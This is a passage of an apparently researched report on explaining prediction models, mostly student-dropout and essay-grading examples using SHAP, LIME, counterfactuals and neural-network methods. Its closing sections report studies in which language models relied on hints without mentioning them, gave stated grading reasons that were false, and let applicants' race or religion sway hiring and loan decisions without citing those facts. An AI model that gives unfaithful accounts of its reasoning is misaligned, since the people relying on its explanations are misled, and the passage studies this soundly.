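Many dropout models are collections of decision trees. For these models, TreeSHAP can calculate exact Shapley values without trying every subset of inputs. It works through the branches of each tree and then adds up the results, which it can do because Shapley values are linear.

TreeSHAP has two versions, which treat absent features differently. The background version fills them in from a set of reference cases, as above. The path-dependent version needs no reference cases. According to *QuadraSHAP* (2026), this version follows the student's own branch where a tree splits on a present feature, and follows both branches where it splits on an absent one, weighting each branch by the share of training cases that took it.

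Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, note that path-dependent SHAP can give different explanations for equivalent trees. The toy model's flag, which the college gives to exactly those students who have both a missing login and missing assignments, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a tree outputs 100 for a flag and 0 otherwise. Of 100 training students, 20 have both features, 20 have only the missing login, 5 have only the missing assignments and 55 have neither. The developer can put either feature first in the tree without changing any student's output.

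| Method | Points for L | Points for M |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree splits on L first | 45 | 35 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on M first | 12.5 | 67.5 |
| Background, either tree | 32.5 | 47.5 |

The student and the predictions are the same for both trees. A teacher would learn from the first tree that the missing login mattered most, but with the second, the missing assignments would seem to matter more than five times as much as the login.

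Analysts cannot assume they know which version they are using. Wettenstein and colleagues describe the path-dependent version as the more widely used, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP use the background version by default. Speed is now a weaker reason than it was to prefer path-dependent values. Nadel and Wettenstein's program explained three million predictions against five million background cases in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 44 minutes for the best earlier method. Wettenstein and colleagues have also replaced the TreeSHAP code in XGBoost, a popular library for tree models, with a faster version. The new code still calculates path-dependent values, so the problem with equivalent trees remains.

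### When features go together

Students who stop logging in also tend to stop handing in work. Researchers disagree about what v should do with such correlations.

Take an evening class in which everyone is part-time. Half the students have both a missing login and missing assignments, and score 80. The other half have neither, and score 15. The class average is 47.5, so the example student is 32.5 points above it. When only the login is present, the software has to fill in the assignments, and it can do so in two ways:

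- **Breaking the correlation** means drawing the assignments from the whole class, whatever the login. Papers call this the marginal or interventional approach. The attributions are L 11.25 and M 21.25.
- **Conditioning on the correlation** means drawing them only from classmates who also haven't logged in. Papers call this the conditional or observational approach. The attributions are L 16.25 and M 16.25.

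Breaking the correlation shows, correctly, that the model gives more points for missing assignments. But it uses scores for students who have one feature without the other, and this class has no such students. Conditioning avoids these imaginary students, but it cannot separate the two features' effects, because knowing either feature reveals the other.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by conditioning and broke the correlation only as an approximation, for use when features are independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation should have been the definition. In their simplest example, a model outputs its first input and ignores its second, but the two inputs are always equal. Conditioning gives the second input half the credit. This does not violate the dummy property, because the property applies to v,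 and conditioning produces a v that depends on the second input even though the model does not.

The main objection to breaking the correlation is that a model may behave strangely on cases unlike any in its training data. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots the artificial cases for two correlated features and finds that some lie well outside the training data, where the model has to extrapolate. But conditioning is difficult in practice because, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out, it requires a separate model of how the features are related, which could also be wrong.

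In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between breaking the correlation and conditioning should depend on the purpose, and they tested this on two tasks. In the first, they ranked the features behind each loan applicant's predicted risk of default and set them to the average one by one. The risk fell faster when the ranking came from attributions that break the correlation. This was nearly guaranteed, because they used a logistic regression, and for a linear score that kind of attribution is exactly the change from setting the feature to its average. In the second task, they simulated patients' responses to a drug using 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditioning recovered more of the 40, which suits a biologist looking for genes to test, who doesn't much mind which of several related genes a particular model used.

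Chen and colleagues also suggest that conditioning could help reveal bias, because it can give credit to a feature that developers left out of the model. An auditor of the Dutch student-grant rule could in principle have included migration background this way, although comparing the groups' average scores would have been simpler.

How much the choice matters depends on the data. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) compared rankings from the two approaches using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. τ was about 0.8 on insurance data but only 0.47 to 0.58 on Californian house prices, where features such as latitude and longitude are strongly correlated. The study's default is the approach that breaks correlations between features, but it recommends reporting both when correlations are strong. The default seems sensible when a student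 questions a flag, because the dispute is about what the model did with that student's record.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". To explain a case, it:

1. makes altered copies of the case by changing some of its features
2. asks the black box for a prediction for each copy
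3. gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original
4. fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the weighted predictions.

The simple model's slopes are the explanation. If f(z) is the black box's output for a copy z, and g(z) is the simple model's, LIME looks for the g that minimises:

Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

The weight π(z) equals exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ is the neighbourhood width. When σ is small, only the closest copies count for much. Ω(g) penalises complexity and can be a cap on the number of features in the explanation.

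The toy model has only eight cases, so LIME can use them all. The table gives the slopes for three neighbourhoods. In the middle row, σ is 1 and D² is the number of features that differ from the example student's.

| Neighbourhood | Slope for L | Slope for M | Slope for P |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight cases, equal weight | 22.5 | 37.5 | 10 |
| All eight cases, width 1 | 28.3 | 45.6 | 12.3 |
| The student and the three cases with one change | 35 | 55 | 15 |

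The first row matches the Shapley values for a student with none of the features because this model has no interaction among three features. The match does not generally hold for other models. Each slope in the last row is the number of points the example student would lose if only that feature changed. Those slopes add up to 105, more than the student's whole score, because each interaction counts in full for both of its features.

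As the neighbourhood narrows, the slopes shift from the average effects across all kinds of students towards the effects for this student. A teacher who wants to know how logging in would change this student's score needs a narrow neighbourhood. A wide one gives something closer to a summary of the model, and its slopes don't have to add up to the student's score (its line gives the example student 71.25 instead of 80). Neither width is wrong, but an explanation is hard to interpret if it doesn't state the width used.

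LIME and KernelSHAP fit almost the same regression with different weights. LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the student. KernelSHAP gives more weight to copies that resemble either the student or the reference, and its regression must match the model's predictions for those two exactly. Lundberg and Lee fairly criticise LIME's weights as heuristic, but fixing the weights by rule also prevents the analyst from concentrating on copies more similar to the student.

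Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may be unfaithful if the black box is highly nonlinear even close to the case, and they suggest measuring how well the linear model matches the black box on the altered copies. On a laptop, LIME explained a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds, using 5,000 copies.

### Anchors

A slope doesn't show how far from the student it still applies. In 2018 the same three researchers proposed anchors to address this. An anchor is a rule about a few of a person's features. When the rule holds, the model's decision stays the same with at least a stated probability as the other features vary. The analyst chooses the probability, often 95%, and the software searches for a rule that meets it and covers as many people as possible.

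For the example student, "no login for a week and two or more assignments missing" is an anchor with a probability of 100%. A student who meets both conditions scores 65 or 80, depending on part-time enrolment. The college flags both scores, so the rule can leave out part-time enrolment.

"Two or more assignments missing" is a shorter rule that would cover more people. The probability that it holds depends on how the software fills in the logins, so correlation is a problem here too. Among the 100 students in the TreeSHAP example, 25 have missing assignments and 20 of those also haven't logged in, so the rule holds for 80% of the real students it covers. If the software draws logins from all 100 students, of whom 40 haven't logged in, the figure is 40%. The rule fails a 95% requirement either way, but it would pass a 75% requirement only with the first method.

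An anchor is easier to read than a list of numbers, and a teacher can check whether it applies to another student. But it doesn't rank the features or give the decision for students the rule doesn't cover.

### Attributions for university students in Budapest

*Interpretable Dropout Prediction* (Nagy and Molontay, 2023) applied both SHAP and LIME to a model that predicted graduation from 11 features, mainly school grades and the results of the Hungarian school-leaving exam. The data covered 8,508 students who had enrolled at the Budapest University of Technology and Economics between 2013 and 2017 and had since graduated or dropped out. Nagy and Molontay trained the model on students who enrolled up to 2016 and tested it on the 2,110 who enrolled in 2017, which is closer to real use than a random split.

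The best model was CatBoost, which combines many decision trees. Given one graduate and one dropout, it scored the graduate higher 77% of the time. Logistic regression did so 73% of the time, and an Explainable Boosting Classifier, which is designed to be readable, did so 76% of the time. Rudin could reasonably question whether a gain of one percentage point over the readable model justifies using a black box.

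The average predicted chance of graduating was 0.67, and the SHAP values show how much each input moved a student's prediction above or below it. One student's prediction was only 0.27, mainly because of a four-year gap between school and university, a low mark in mathematics and a low grade average, and no factor raised it. Another student's prediction was exactly average because a good mark in the chosen subject and a prompt start at university offset weak marks in mathematics and history. Someone who saw only the score might have missed these strengths and weaknesses. LIME picked out the same factors in the same directions for the four students whom Nagy and Molontay present, but gave more importance to the gap before university.

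These attributions don't show what causes students to graduate. A higher mark in a foreign language lowers the predicted chance of graduating, but that is no reason for applicants to neglect the language. Very high marks in history also lower the prediction. Nagy and Molontay suspect that this is because students who take the advanced history exam usually haven't taken advanced mathematics. If so, the history mark is a sign of weaker preparation for a technical degree, and a student with the same preparation in mathematics but a lower history mark would be no more likely to graduate.

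Janzing and colleagues distinguish what causes a model's output from what causes the real-world outcome. Changing an input changes what the program calculates, so a model's inputs do cause its output. But attributions don't show whether the corresponding facts about a student cause that student to graduate. A low attribution doesn't show that a subject is unimportant either. Nagy and Molontay found that the history and Hungarian marks had no significant effect in their logistic regression alongside the overall school average, but each mark became significant when they removed the other two correlated features.

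Attributions also don't show what would help a student. Nagy and Molontay recommend remedial mathematics for the student with the average prediction. That may well be a good idea, but their data include no test of remedial courses, so the support for it comes from general knowledge about technical degrees. Some inputs, such as the other student's four-year gap, can't be changed at all.

Even as a guide to the model, an attribution can mislead someone who wants a different prediction. The toy model's missing login has a Shapley value of 22.5, but logging in would lower the example student's score by 35. An attribution also may not show which way an input should change. The student with the average prediction had 87 points in mathematics, on a scale where an advanced exam can earn up to 135, and the attribution for that mark was negative. Nagy and Molontay point out that this alone does not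 show whether 87 was too low or too high. They worked that out by plotting all the students' attributions against their marks. For one student, it is simpler to give the model a higher mark and see what it predicts.

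## Finding what would have changed the prediction: counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes how some of the model's inputs would have to differ, with the rest kept the same, to change its prediction. For example, it might give the income that would have got a loan approved. Many different changes would usually alter a prediction, but small ones tend to be the most useful, so the software looks for the case closest to the real one that gets the desired result.

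### Searching for a nearby case

Wachter and colleagues turn this into a quantity to minimise:

λ × [ f(x′) − y′ ]² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real case, x′ is the altered copy, f is the model, y′ is the desired score and d is a measure of distance. The first term penalises a copy for missing the desired score, and the second penalises it for moving away from the real case. The software finds the best copy, raises λ, and repeats until the prediction is close enough to y′.

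The answer depends heavily on the choice of d. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict first-year law school grades from race, earlier grade average and score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. The network predicted below-average grades for one student, and they asked what would have raised the prediction to average.

| How the distance is measured | Grade average | LSAT score |
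|---|---|---|
| (The real student) | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared differences | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, scaled by standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute differences, scaled by median absolute deviation | 2.7 | 34.9 |

The first measure produced an impossible grade average of 8.4 because it treats one grade point as equal to one LSAT point, although grade averages vary much less. Wachter and colleagues prefer the last measure, which divides each feature's change by the median distance of that feature's values from their median. This measure tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the result easier to explain.

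This scaling can fail for yes/no features. If 40 of 100 students haven't logged in for a week, the other 60 share the median value, so the median deviation is zero and the formula divides by zero. A common alternative is to add 1 to the distance for each yes/no feature that changes.

### DiCE and the contrastive explanation method

A single counterfactual may be no use to the person who receives it. DiCE, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced, looks for several at once. It minimises:

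average miss + λ₁ × average distance from the real case − λ₂ × diversity

For two counterfactuals a distance D apart, the diversity is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is zero if they are identical. For larger sets, it is the determinant of a table of similarities. Suppose DiCE compares two pairs for the example student and measures distance by the number of features that differ. The first pair, "log in" and "have no missing assignments", has a diversity of 0.89. The second, "log in" and "log in and study full-time", has a diversity of 0.75. DiCE selects the first pair because it is more diverse and needs fewer changes.

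DiCE also changes how the search penalizes predictions. A search that aims for a score of 0 would alter all three of the example student's features, although changing one is enough to remove the flag. DiCE stops penalizing a prediction once it is safely past the threshold. Mothilal and colleagues tested the method on data about income, credit and bail, and nearly all its counterfactuals were valid, meaning that they changed the decision. When asked for more counterfactuals, simpler methods increasingly returned duplicates or failures. Making DiCE's counterfactuals diverse also put them further from the real case.

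The contrastive explanation method (CEM) instead looks for what keeps a prediction the same. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) borrows two terms from medicine. A pertinent positive is a minimal set of present features that is enough for the classification, and a pertinent negative is a minimal set of features that must stay absent. For example, a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, but the absence of phlegm and chills points to flu.

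For the example student, the missing login and missing assignments are the pertinent positive, because together they are enough for a flag. The student has no pertinent negative, since every feature is already present. A part-time classmate has logged in but has missing assignments, which gives a score of 45. The classmate's pertinent negative is the missing login, which would raise the score to 80. The classmate can learn from CEM what to avoid, but the example student can't learn how to lose the flag, because CEM's pertinent negatives only add features. With numerical features, someone also has to decide which value counts as "absent". This is easier for a pixel, which can be blank, than for a student's attendance.

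To find a pertinent negative, CEM minimises:

c × (failure to change the class) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

Here δ is the change to the input, and the two middle terms keep it small and limited to a few features. AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress typical cases and reconstruct them. It tends to reconstruct unusual cases badly, so the last term discourages unrealistic cases.

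### Changing the prediction without changing the outcome

The example student scores 80, and the college flags anyone at 50 or above. Changing one feature at a time gives these results:

| Change | New score | Flagged | Shapley value of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in | 45 | no | 22.5 |
| Have no missing assignments | 25 | no | 37.5 |
| Study full-time | 65 | yes | 10 |

Missing assignments have the largest attribution, but logging in is the easiest way to remove the flag. Logging in takes a minute and probably does nothing to keep the student in college. It could even harm the student, because a college that offers tutoring only to flagged students would stop offering it to this one.

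*Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) stresses that counterfactual methods search the trained model. Like attributions, they therefore don't show what would help a student stay. This matters less to a loan applicant, whose immediate aim is to change the lender's decision, although an applicant who meets the model's criteria without becoming better able to repay may end up in default. A student's aim is to finish the course, and removing the flag is no use if they don't finish.

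Causal knowledge is also necessary to predict the new score correctly. If the college accepts assignments only through its online platform, the student has to log in to submit them. Catching up would then change both features and bring the score down to 15. The table's figure of 25 is for a student who hands in work online without logging in, which is impossible.

But 25 is the right figure if the college recorded the assignments as missing by mistake, because correcting one entry doesn't alter the others. Wachter and colleagues defend counterfactuals that ignore causes, arguing that people can use them to check their records for errors like this, and that accurate causal models are hard to build and explain. This defence is reasonable when counterfactuals are used to describe a model, but a college that tells students what to do is making a causal claim, even if it has no causal model.

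*Causal Discovery and Counterfactual Explanations for Personalized Student Learning* (2023) uses a method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to make recommendations from a causal model. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a student's grade equals 40, plus 5 for each assignment submitted, plus a personal term for everything the model leaves out. The calculation has three steps:

1. A student who submitted four assignments and got 55 must have a personal term of −5.
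2. Set the number of assignments to six, whatever would normally have determined it.
3. Keep the personal term at −5 and recalculate, which gives a grade of 65.

The answer depends on 5 being the true effect of an extra assignment. The true effect may be smaller if hard-working students both submit more assignments and learn more for other reasons. The method also assumes that the personal term stays the same when the student's behaviour changes.

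### What makes a counterfactual usable as advice

Recourse means steps a person can take to get a better decision in future, assuming that the present one is correct. A counterfactual can provide recourse only if the person can change the features involved. In one of Mothilal and colleagues' examples, a model predicted that a single woman of 22 with a high-school education would earn no more than $50,000. One of DiCE's counterfactuals for her was a married man of 65 with a master's degree. Staff could prevent this by listing the features that DiCE may change and setting a range for each. The range should also reflect direction, since a student can gain a qualification but not lose one. Some cases need a conversation, because the rules may allow a part-time student to switch to full-time study when a job and children make that difficult.

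A counterfactual may combine changes that are possible separately but not together. Nearly 80% of the counterfactuals that Mothilal and colleagues checked changed the person's education, and over a third of those were infeasible, mostly because they gave someone a higher degree without making them older. Mothilal and colleagues removed these with a rule that anyone who gains education must also get older, but such rules catch only the problems people anticipate. A broader check measures how far each counterfactual is from the nearest real case, though a causally impossible case can still be close to real ones.

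Advice should also involve few changes, and software can count them. But the count is a crude guide to effort, because logging in once and earning a university degree each count as one change. A better distance measure would weight each change by how hard students or advisers say it is.

The advice also has to remain correct after the institution retrains its model, as Wisconsin did every year. DiCE assumes that the model stays the same. If retraining raised every score in the toy model by 6 points, a student who had followed the advice to log in would score 51 and be flagged again, while one who had also caught up on assignments would score 21. A college can test for this by retraining the model on newer or resampled data and running the same counterfactuals through it.

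Counterfactuals that barely cross the threshold are likely to fail this test. A larger margin makes them safer but requires the student to change more. *DiCE-Extended* (2025) adds robustness constraints to DiCE. The performance of models trained on the original data dropped notably when they classified DiCE's counterfactuals, and was better on those from the extended method. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well the advice would work with a model trained on next year's students.

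### Counterfactuals for Open University students

In *The Actionable Explanations for Student Success Prediction Models*, Cavus and Kuzilek compared counterfactual methods on data from a science and technology course at the Open University, a British distance-learning institution. A random forest used 14 features to predict whether students would pass their last marked assignment. The researchers removed 675 students who had withdrawn and 500 who had not submitted every assignment, so the remaining 1,108 did not include many of the students most in need of advice.

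The model predicted that 12 students would fail. Cavus and Kuzilek generated counterfactuals for them with three methods:

- **WhatIf** returns the most similar real students who got the other prediction.
- **NICE** also starts from similar real students, and the analyst can ask it for either the smallest distance or the fewest changes.
- **MOC** searches for good compromises between validity, closeness, few changes and plausibility.

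Lower figures are better in the last three columns, which show averages.

| Method | Counterfactuals produced | Features changed | Distance from the student | Distance from real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 191 | 1.62 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| NICE, smallest distance | 39 | 1.95 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| NICE, fewest changes | 19 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| WhatIf | 120 | 8.69 | 0.10 | 0 |

Cavus and Kuzilek recommend the version of NICE that makes the fewest changes. MOC offered more counterfactuals to choose from, but it was the only method whose counterfactuals sometimes missed the desired prediction. WhatIf's counterfactuals are real students, so they are perfectly plausible but differ from the original student in many ways.

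Cavus and Kuzilek meant to hold eight features fixed, including past marks, gender, disability and region. The six that could change were the number of credits the student was taking and five counts of clicks on parts of the course website. WhatIf changed 8.69 features on average, so it must have altered some that were meant to be fixed. The recommended method always changed exactly one feature, so its advice to a failing student would nearly always be to change how often they click on something. Its excellent scores for closeness and simplicity don't measure whether that advice would help anyone pass.

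### KTCF and knowledge tracing

Knowledge tracing gives more educational content to work with. A knowledge-tracing model estimates what a student has mastered from a sequence of right and wrong answers, each linked to a concept such as decimal division, and predicts whether the student will get the next question right. Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *KTCF*, present a method that finds which past wrong answers would have had to be right for the model to predict success on a chosen concept. It minimises:

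prediction loss + 0.1 × (number of answers changed) + 0.001 × (total distance to the chosen concept)

The distance comes from a map of 1,175 mathematical concepts that links related ones. KTCF can change answers only from wrong to right. It then arranges the concepts into a short route through the map that ends at the chosen concept, so that a student can study them in order.

Kim and colleagues tested KTCF on 200 cases from a large mathematics dataset, all from students who had answered more than 45% of questions incorrectly. The underlying model predicted answers with 82.5% accuracy. KTCF did best when its search started from the student's real answers with a little random noise added. Wachter and colleagues' method and DiCE started from random answers.

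| Method | Valid counterfactuals | Average answers changed | Right answers changed to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 72.5% | 67.4 | 40.5 |
| DiCE | 88.0% | 75.6 | 35.3 |
| KTCF, noisy start | 93.0% | 49.8 | 0 |
| KTCF, random start | 72.0% | 54.0 | 0 |

KTCF has higher validity than DiCE with the noisy start but lower validity with the random one. The zeros in the last column follow from KTCF's rule. DiCE can also restrict which features change, so the test would have been fairer if both methods had used the same rule. KTCF changes fewer answers than DiCE from either start, but 50 answers is still about a quarter of the student's history.

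In one example, the chosen concept was identifying leap years. KTCF listed four other concepts to work on: odd and even numbers, remainders, calendar cycles and counting multiples. DiCE listed 16, including magic squares and a type of chart. A teacher could use the shorter list. But KTCF changes 50 answers on average, so many of its lists are probably longer than this one.

The counterfactual describes a student who had already shown mastery of remainders, but the real student can't change past answers and can only practise remainders now. Practice may well help with leap years, since the calculation uses remainders, but the model can't show that. Kim and colleagues leave a study of students' learning to future work.

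### Do students who receive the advice do better?

Most of the evidence doesn't show whether explanations improve students' results. *iLLuMinaTE* (2024), for example, asked students to rate explanations, including some from CEM, for qualities such as usefulness and trustworthiness, and to name the main action they would take in the next week. Their answers show what they like and intend to do, but students don't carry out many of their plans to study. Evidence on learning dashboards, which show students data about their progress, is also weak. A review presented by SoLAR (2025), the Society for Learning Analytics Research, found no well-powered study with proper randomisation, and most of the effects on performance were small or negligible.

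*A feedback component that leverages counterfactual explanations for smart learning support* (Günther, Haag and colleagues, 2023) describes a system from the University of Bamberg that predicts each student's exam result from their online activity and background, using a separate model for each week of the course. A counterfactual method then finds what extra activity would raise the prediction, for example from 60 points to 80. The system shows the student only instructions, such as to rewatch the video of the third lecture or do the quizzes for the first, and not the predicted scores. The researchers planned experiments in two courses. No student would get feedback for the first six weeks, and after that only the treatment group would.

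*Methods, Mechanisms, and Effects of Explainable AI-based Decision Support* (Haag, 2026) reports a field experiment with the system. Students who received the advice spent 80.7% more time per week in the online learning environment than the control group and scored 13.2 points higher on a 90-point exam. The benefit did not depend on how much students tended to procrastinate or how well they monitored their own learning.

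This is much better evidence than a measure of closeness or validity, because students care about the exam and the model does not mark it. The gain is large, at about 15% of the available marks. However, the control group received no feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how much the counterfactuals contributed. A weekly reminder with a few sensible tasks might have worked as well. A future trial could test this by giving one group tasks chosen by the counterfactual method and another group the same number chosen by a teacher.

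## Explaining neural networks and language models

Most of the models described so far use a table of named features. An essay-grading model receives hundreds of words, an image model receives thousands of pixels, and a model of online study may receive every click in order. Models that take inputs like these are usually neural networks. Analysts can still apply SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals to them, but the results are harder to use. A single pixel means nothing by itself, the meaning of "not" depends on the words around it, and the example student could do little with an explanation that one click raised their predicted risk. Analysts therefore tend to group the inputs into sentences, patches of an image or weeks of study, and the attributions depend on the grouping.

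Removing a feature from text is also harder. Switching a student from part-time to full-time still gives a plausible student, but deleting a sentence can make an essay incoherent. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) presents a method for generating counterfactual versions of a student's writing at a different score level. A student may find a rewrite more useful than a list of words, though the rewrite can change several things at once.

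### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how sensitive a model's output is to a small change in one feature of the input. It can miss important features if software calculates it only at the actual input. Suppose an essay grader gives marks for each of the first two sources cited. An essay with three sources earns those marks, but its gradient for sources is zero because a small change from three doesn't affect the grade.

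Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve this by starting from a reference, which they call a baseline, and adding up the gradients along a straight line from there to the real input. The attribution of feature i is:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′) ] dα

Here x is the real input, x′ is the baseline, f is the network, and α is how far along the line the point lies, from 0 to 1.

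The toy model can illustrate this if its three features may take any value between 0 and 1. The baseline is a student with none of the features. At point α on the line, the gradient is 10 + 25α for the missing login, 20 + 35α for missing assignments and 5 + 10α for part-time enrolment. Their averages over the line are 22.5, 37.5 and 10. These match the Shapley values and add up to the same 70 points.

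Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also disagree. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs. If the inputs are 1 and 3 and the baseline is zero for both, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

Integrated gradients require much less computation for large inputs. They take 20 to 300 runs of the network, whereas going through the pixels of a 100-by-100 image one at a time, in a single order, takes 10,000. They also give the same attributions for any two networks that compute the same function, unlike path-dependent TreeSHAP. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its type that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations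 of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they offer new proofs based on different sets of properties.

None of these proofs establishes which baseline to use. For image models, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image. With that baseline, a black pixel always scores zero, because the formula multiplies by the pixel's difference from the baseline. If a diagnostic model relies on a black area of an X-ray, the explanation will assign that area no importance. Sarpong and Commey list a blurred image as another option.

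Choosing a baseline is harder for text. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a baseline of all zeros. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that models that predict the next word, as most chatbots do, never learned to treat zeros as missing information. The model in that paper often saw masked words during training, so a mask is a sensible baseline for it. Ordinary language models have no equally natural baseline.

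### Attention weights

Most language models use a mechanism called attention. For each word, a layer computes weights that add up to 1 and determine how much information it takes from each of the other words. Highlighting the words with the largest weights can seem to explain the model's output, especially because the weights are a real part of the calculation.

However, an attention weight shows only how much information the layer takes from a word, not how that information affects the output. Suppose a grader gives one sentence a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1. If the first is worth 1 point and the second 20, they contribute 0.9 and 2 points, so the sentence with the smaller weight affects the score more. In later layers, the numbers for each word also contain information from other words, so a weight no longer measures the information taken from one word alone.

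Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, note that researchers have debated since 2019 whether attention weights reflect causal importance. Their models rated teachers' feedback to pupils from 1 to 7, using transcripts of 15-minute segments of elementary mathematics lessons. The models had an attention layer that weighted each sentence, but Bueno and colleagues used SHAP to explain the ratings. To test SHAP's attributions, they deleted the ten sentences it ranked most important in each transcript, one at a time. In the model that reacted most, each deletion lowered the rating by 0.033 points on average, compared with 0.008 for random sentences of similar length.

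The attributions therefore picked out sentences that affected the ratings, but the ratings were inaccurate. The trained models were off by 0.96 to 1.00 points on average, compared with 0.96 for giving every lesson the same middling rating. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of such a rating would tell a teacher little about their teaching.

### Looking inside the network

Internal methods analyze a network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. One tool is a probe, a simple model that researchers train to predict something, such as a human rater's grade, from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

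Individual activations can rarely be interpreted on their own. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a language model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate them. It converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, from which it can approximately rebuild the activations. According to *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), researchers interpret an entry in this list by finding the texts that make it largest, or by changing the activations in the corresponding direction and observing how the output changes. Results have been mixed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a 2025 update in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results on practical tasks and gave research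 on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Changing the activations shows more directly what the network uses. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) combined this with probes to study how 25 language models score essays from a test of academic English for college students in Taiwan. On average, the probes' predictions explained 77% of the variation in human grades for the longest task, but only 43% for the shortest.

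The researchers then tested whether the models judged criteria such as grammar and vocabulary separately. They took 26 strong responses and had a language model make each one worse on a single criterion. Two trained raters confirmed that the responses had become worse on the intended criterion. For each criterion, the researchers calculated the average difference between the activations for the original and worsened responses. They called this difference a "direction" and added it to the models' activations during scoring.

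If a model judged grammar separately, adding the grammar direction should raise the score of a response with bad grammar more than adding the vocabulary direction. But the matching direction raised the score by only 0.007 points more than a mismatched one, less than 2% of the effect. The spelling and punctuation direction had the strongest effect, while the one for relevance of argument had no detectable effect. A grader built on such a model could produce a comment that a student lost marks for grammar without judging grammar separately.

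Human raters also let their overall impression affect their marks for separate criteria, so the models may have learned this from people. The models were fairly small, had no training in following instructions, and mostly agreed only modestly with human raters. Commercial graders may work differently. This work is probably about as close as internal methods had come to explaining an essay grade by late 2026, but all the results are averages, so they can't explain why a particular student got their mark.

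### Asking a language model for its reasons

Asking a language model to explain its prediction is much easier, but the explanation may leave out something that affected the prediction. Language models can already grade some exams well. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh (2026) tested them on a computer vision exam taken by 570 students. The best model had an average error of 1.64 marks out of 35, while two human graders differed by 2.61. But adding a short instruction to be a strict grader raised the average error to 8 marks or more for 14 of 17 openly available models. If a model explained its grade by listing mistakes in the answer, a student who lost marks because of that instruction would not find out about it.

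The reason a language model gives for its output is more generated text, and it can be false. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), a grader accepted a student's answer about the hardness of minerals but rejected a version that used synonyms. Its stated reason was that the student had named quartz, but that word did not appear in the answer.

The standard test is to change something in the input and check whether both the decision and the stated reason change accordingly. Suppose the example student's essay gets 58 out of 100, with the comment that it lacks evidence.

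| Change | What should happen | Sign of an unfaithful reason |
|---|---|---|
| Add two relevant sources | The mark rises and the comment changes | The mark stays at 58 |
| Change only the student's name | The mark and the comment stay the same | The mark rises to 63, but the comment still mentions only evidence |

Replacing words with synonyms is a fair test only if the answer keeps its meaning. Another "synonym" in the same study turned "The motor will go on" into "The alarm will go off", and the grader was right to reject it. A language model can also give different answers to the same question, so the tester should run each version several times. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking for an explanation may affect the decision, so if the college asks for a comment with every mark, the tester should too.

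### How often the stated reasons are faithful

Some experiments plant a hint at the answer in the question and check whether the model mentions using it. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can still omit the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which such models mentioned a hint in less than 20% of the cases where they relied on it.

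Training can lead a language model to rely on hints without mentioning them. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), researchers trained a model on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model increasingly followed the hints even when they were wrong, but seldom mentioned them. Altered versions of the training made it rely less on hints and mention them more.

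Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for unmentioned influences on decisions about people. They tested seven language models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Their software suggests facts that might affect a decision, writes pairs of applications that differ in one of them, and compares the decisions. It reports a fact if the effect is statistically significant and the model cites that fact in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. These are some of the results:

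| Decision | Model | Fact | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | GPT-4.1 | Name associated with Black applicants | +3.4 |
| Loan | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority religion | +3.7 |
| Loan | Gemma 3 27B | Formal tone | +4.4 |
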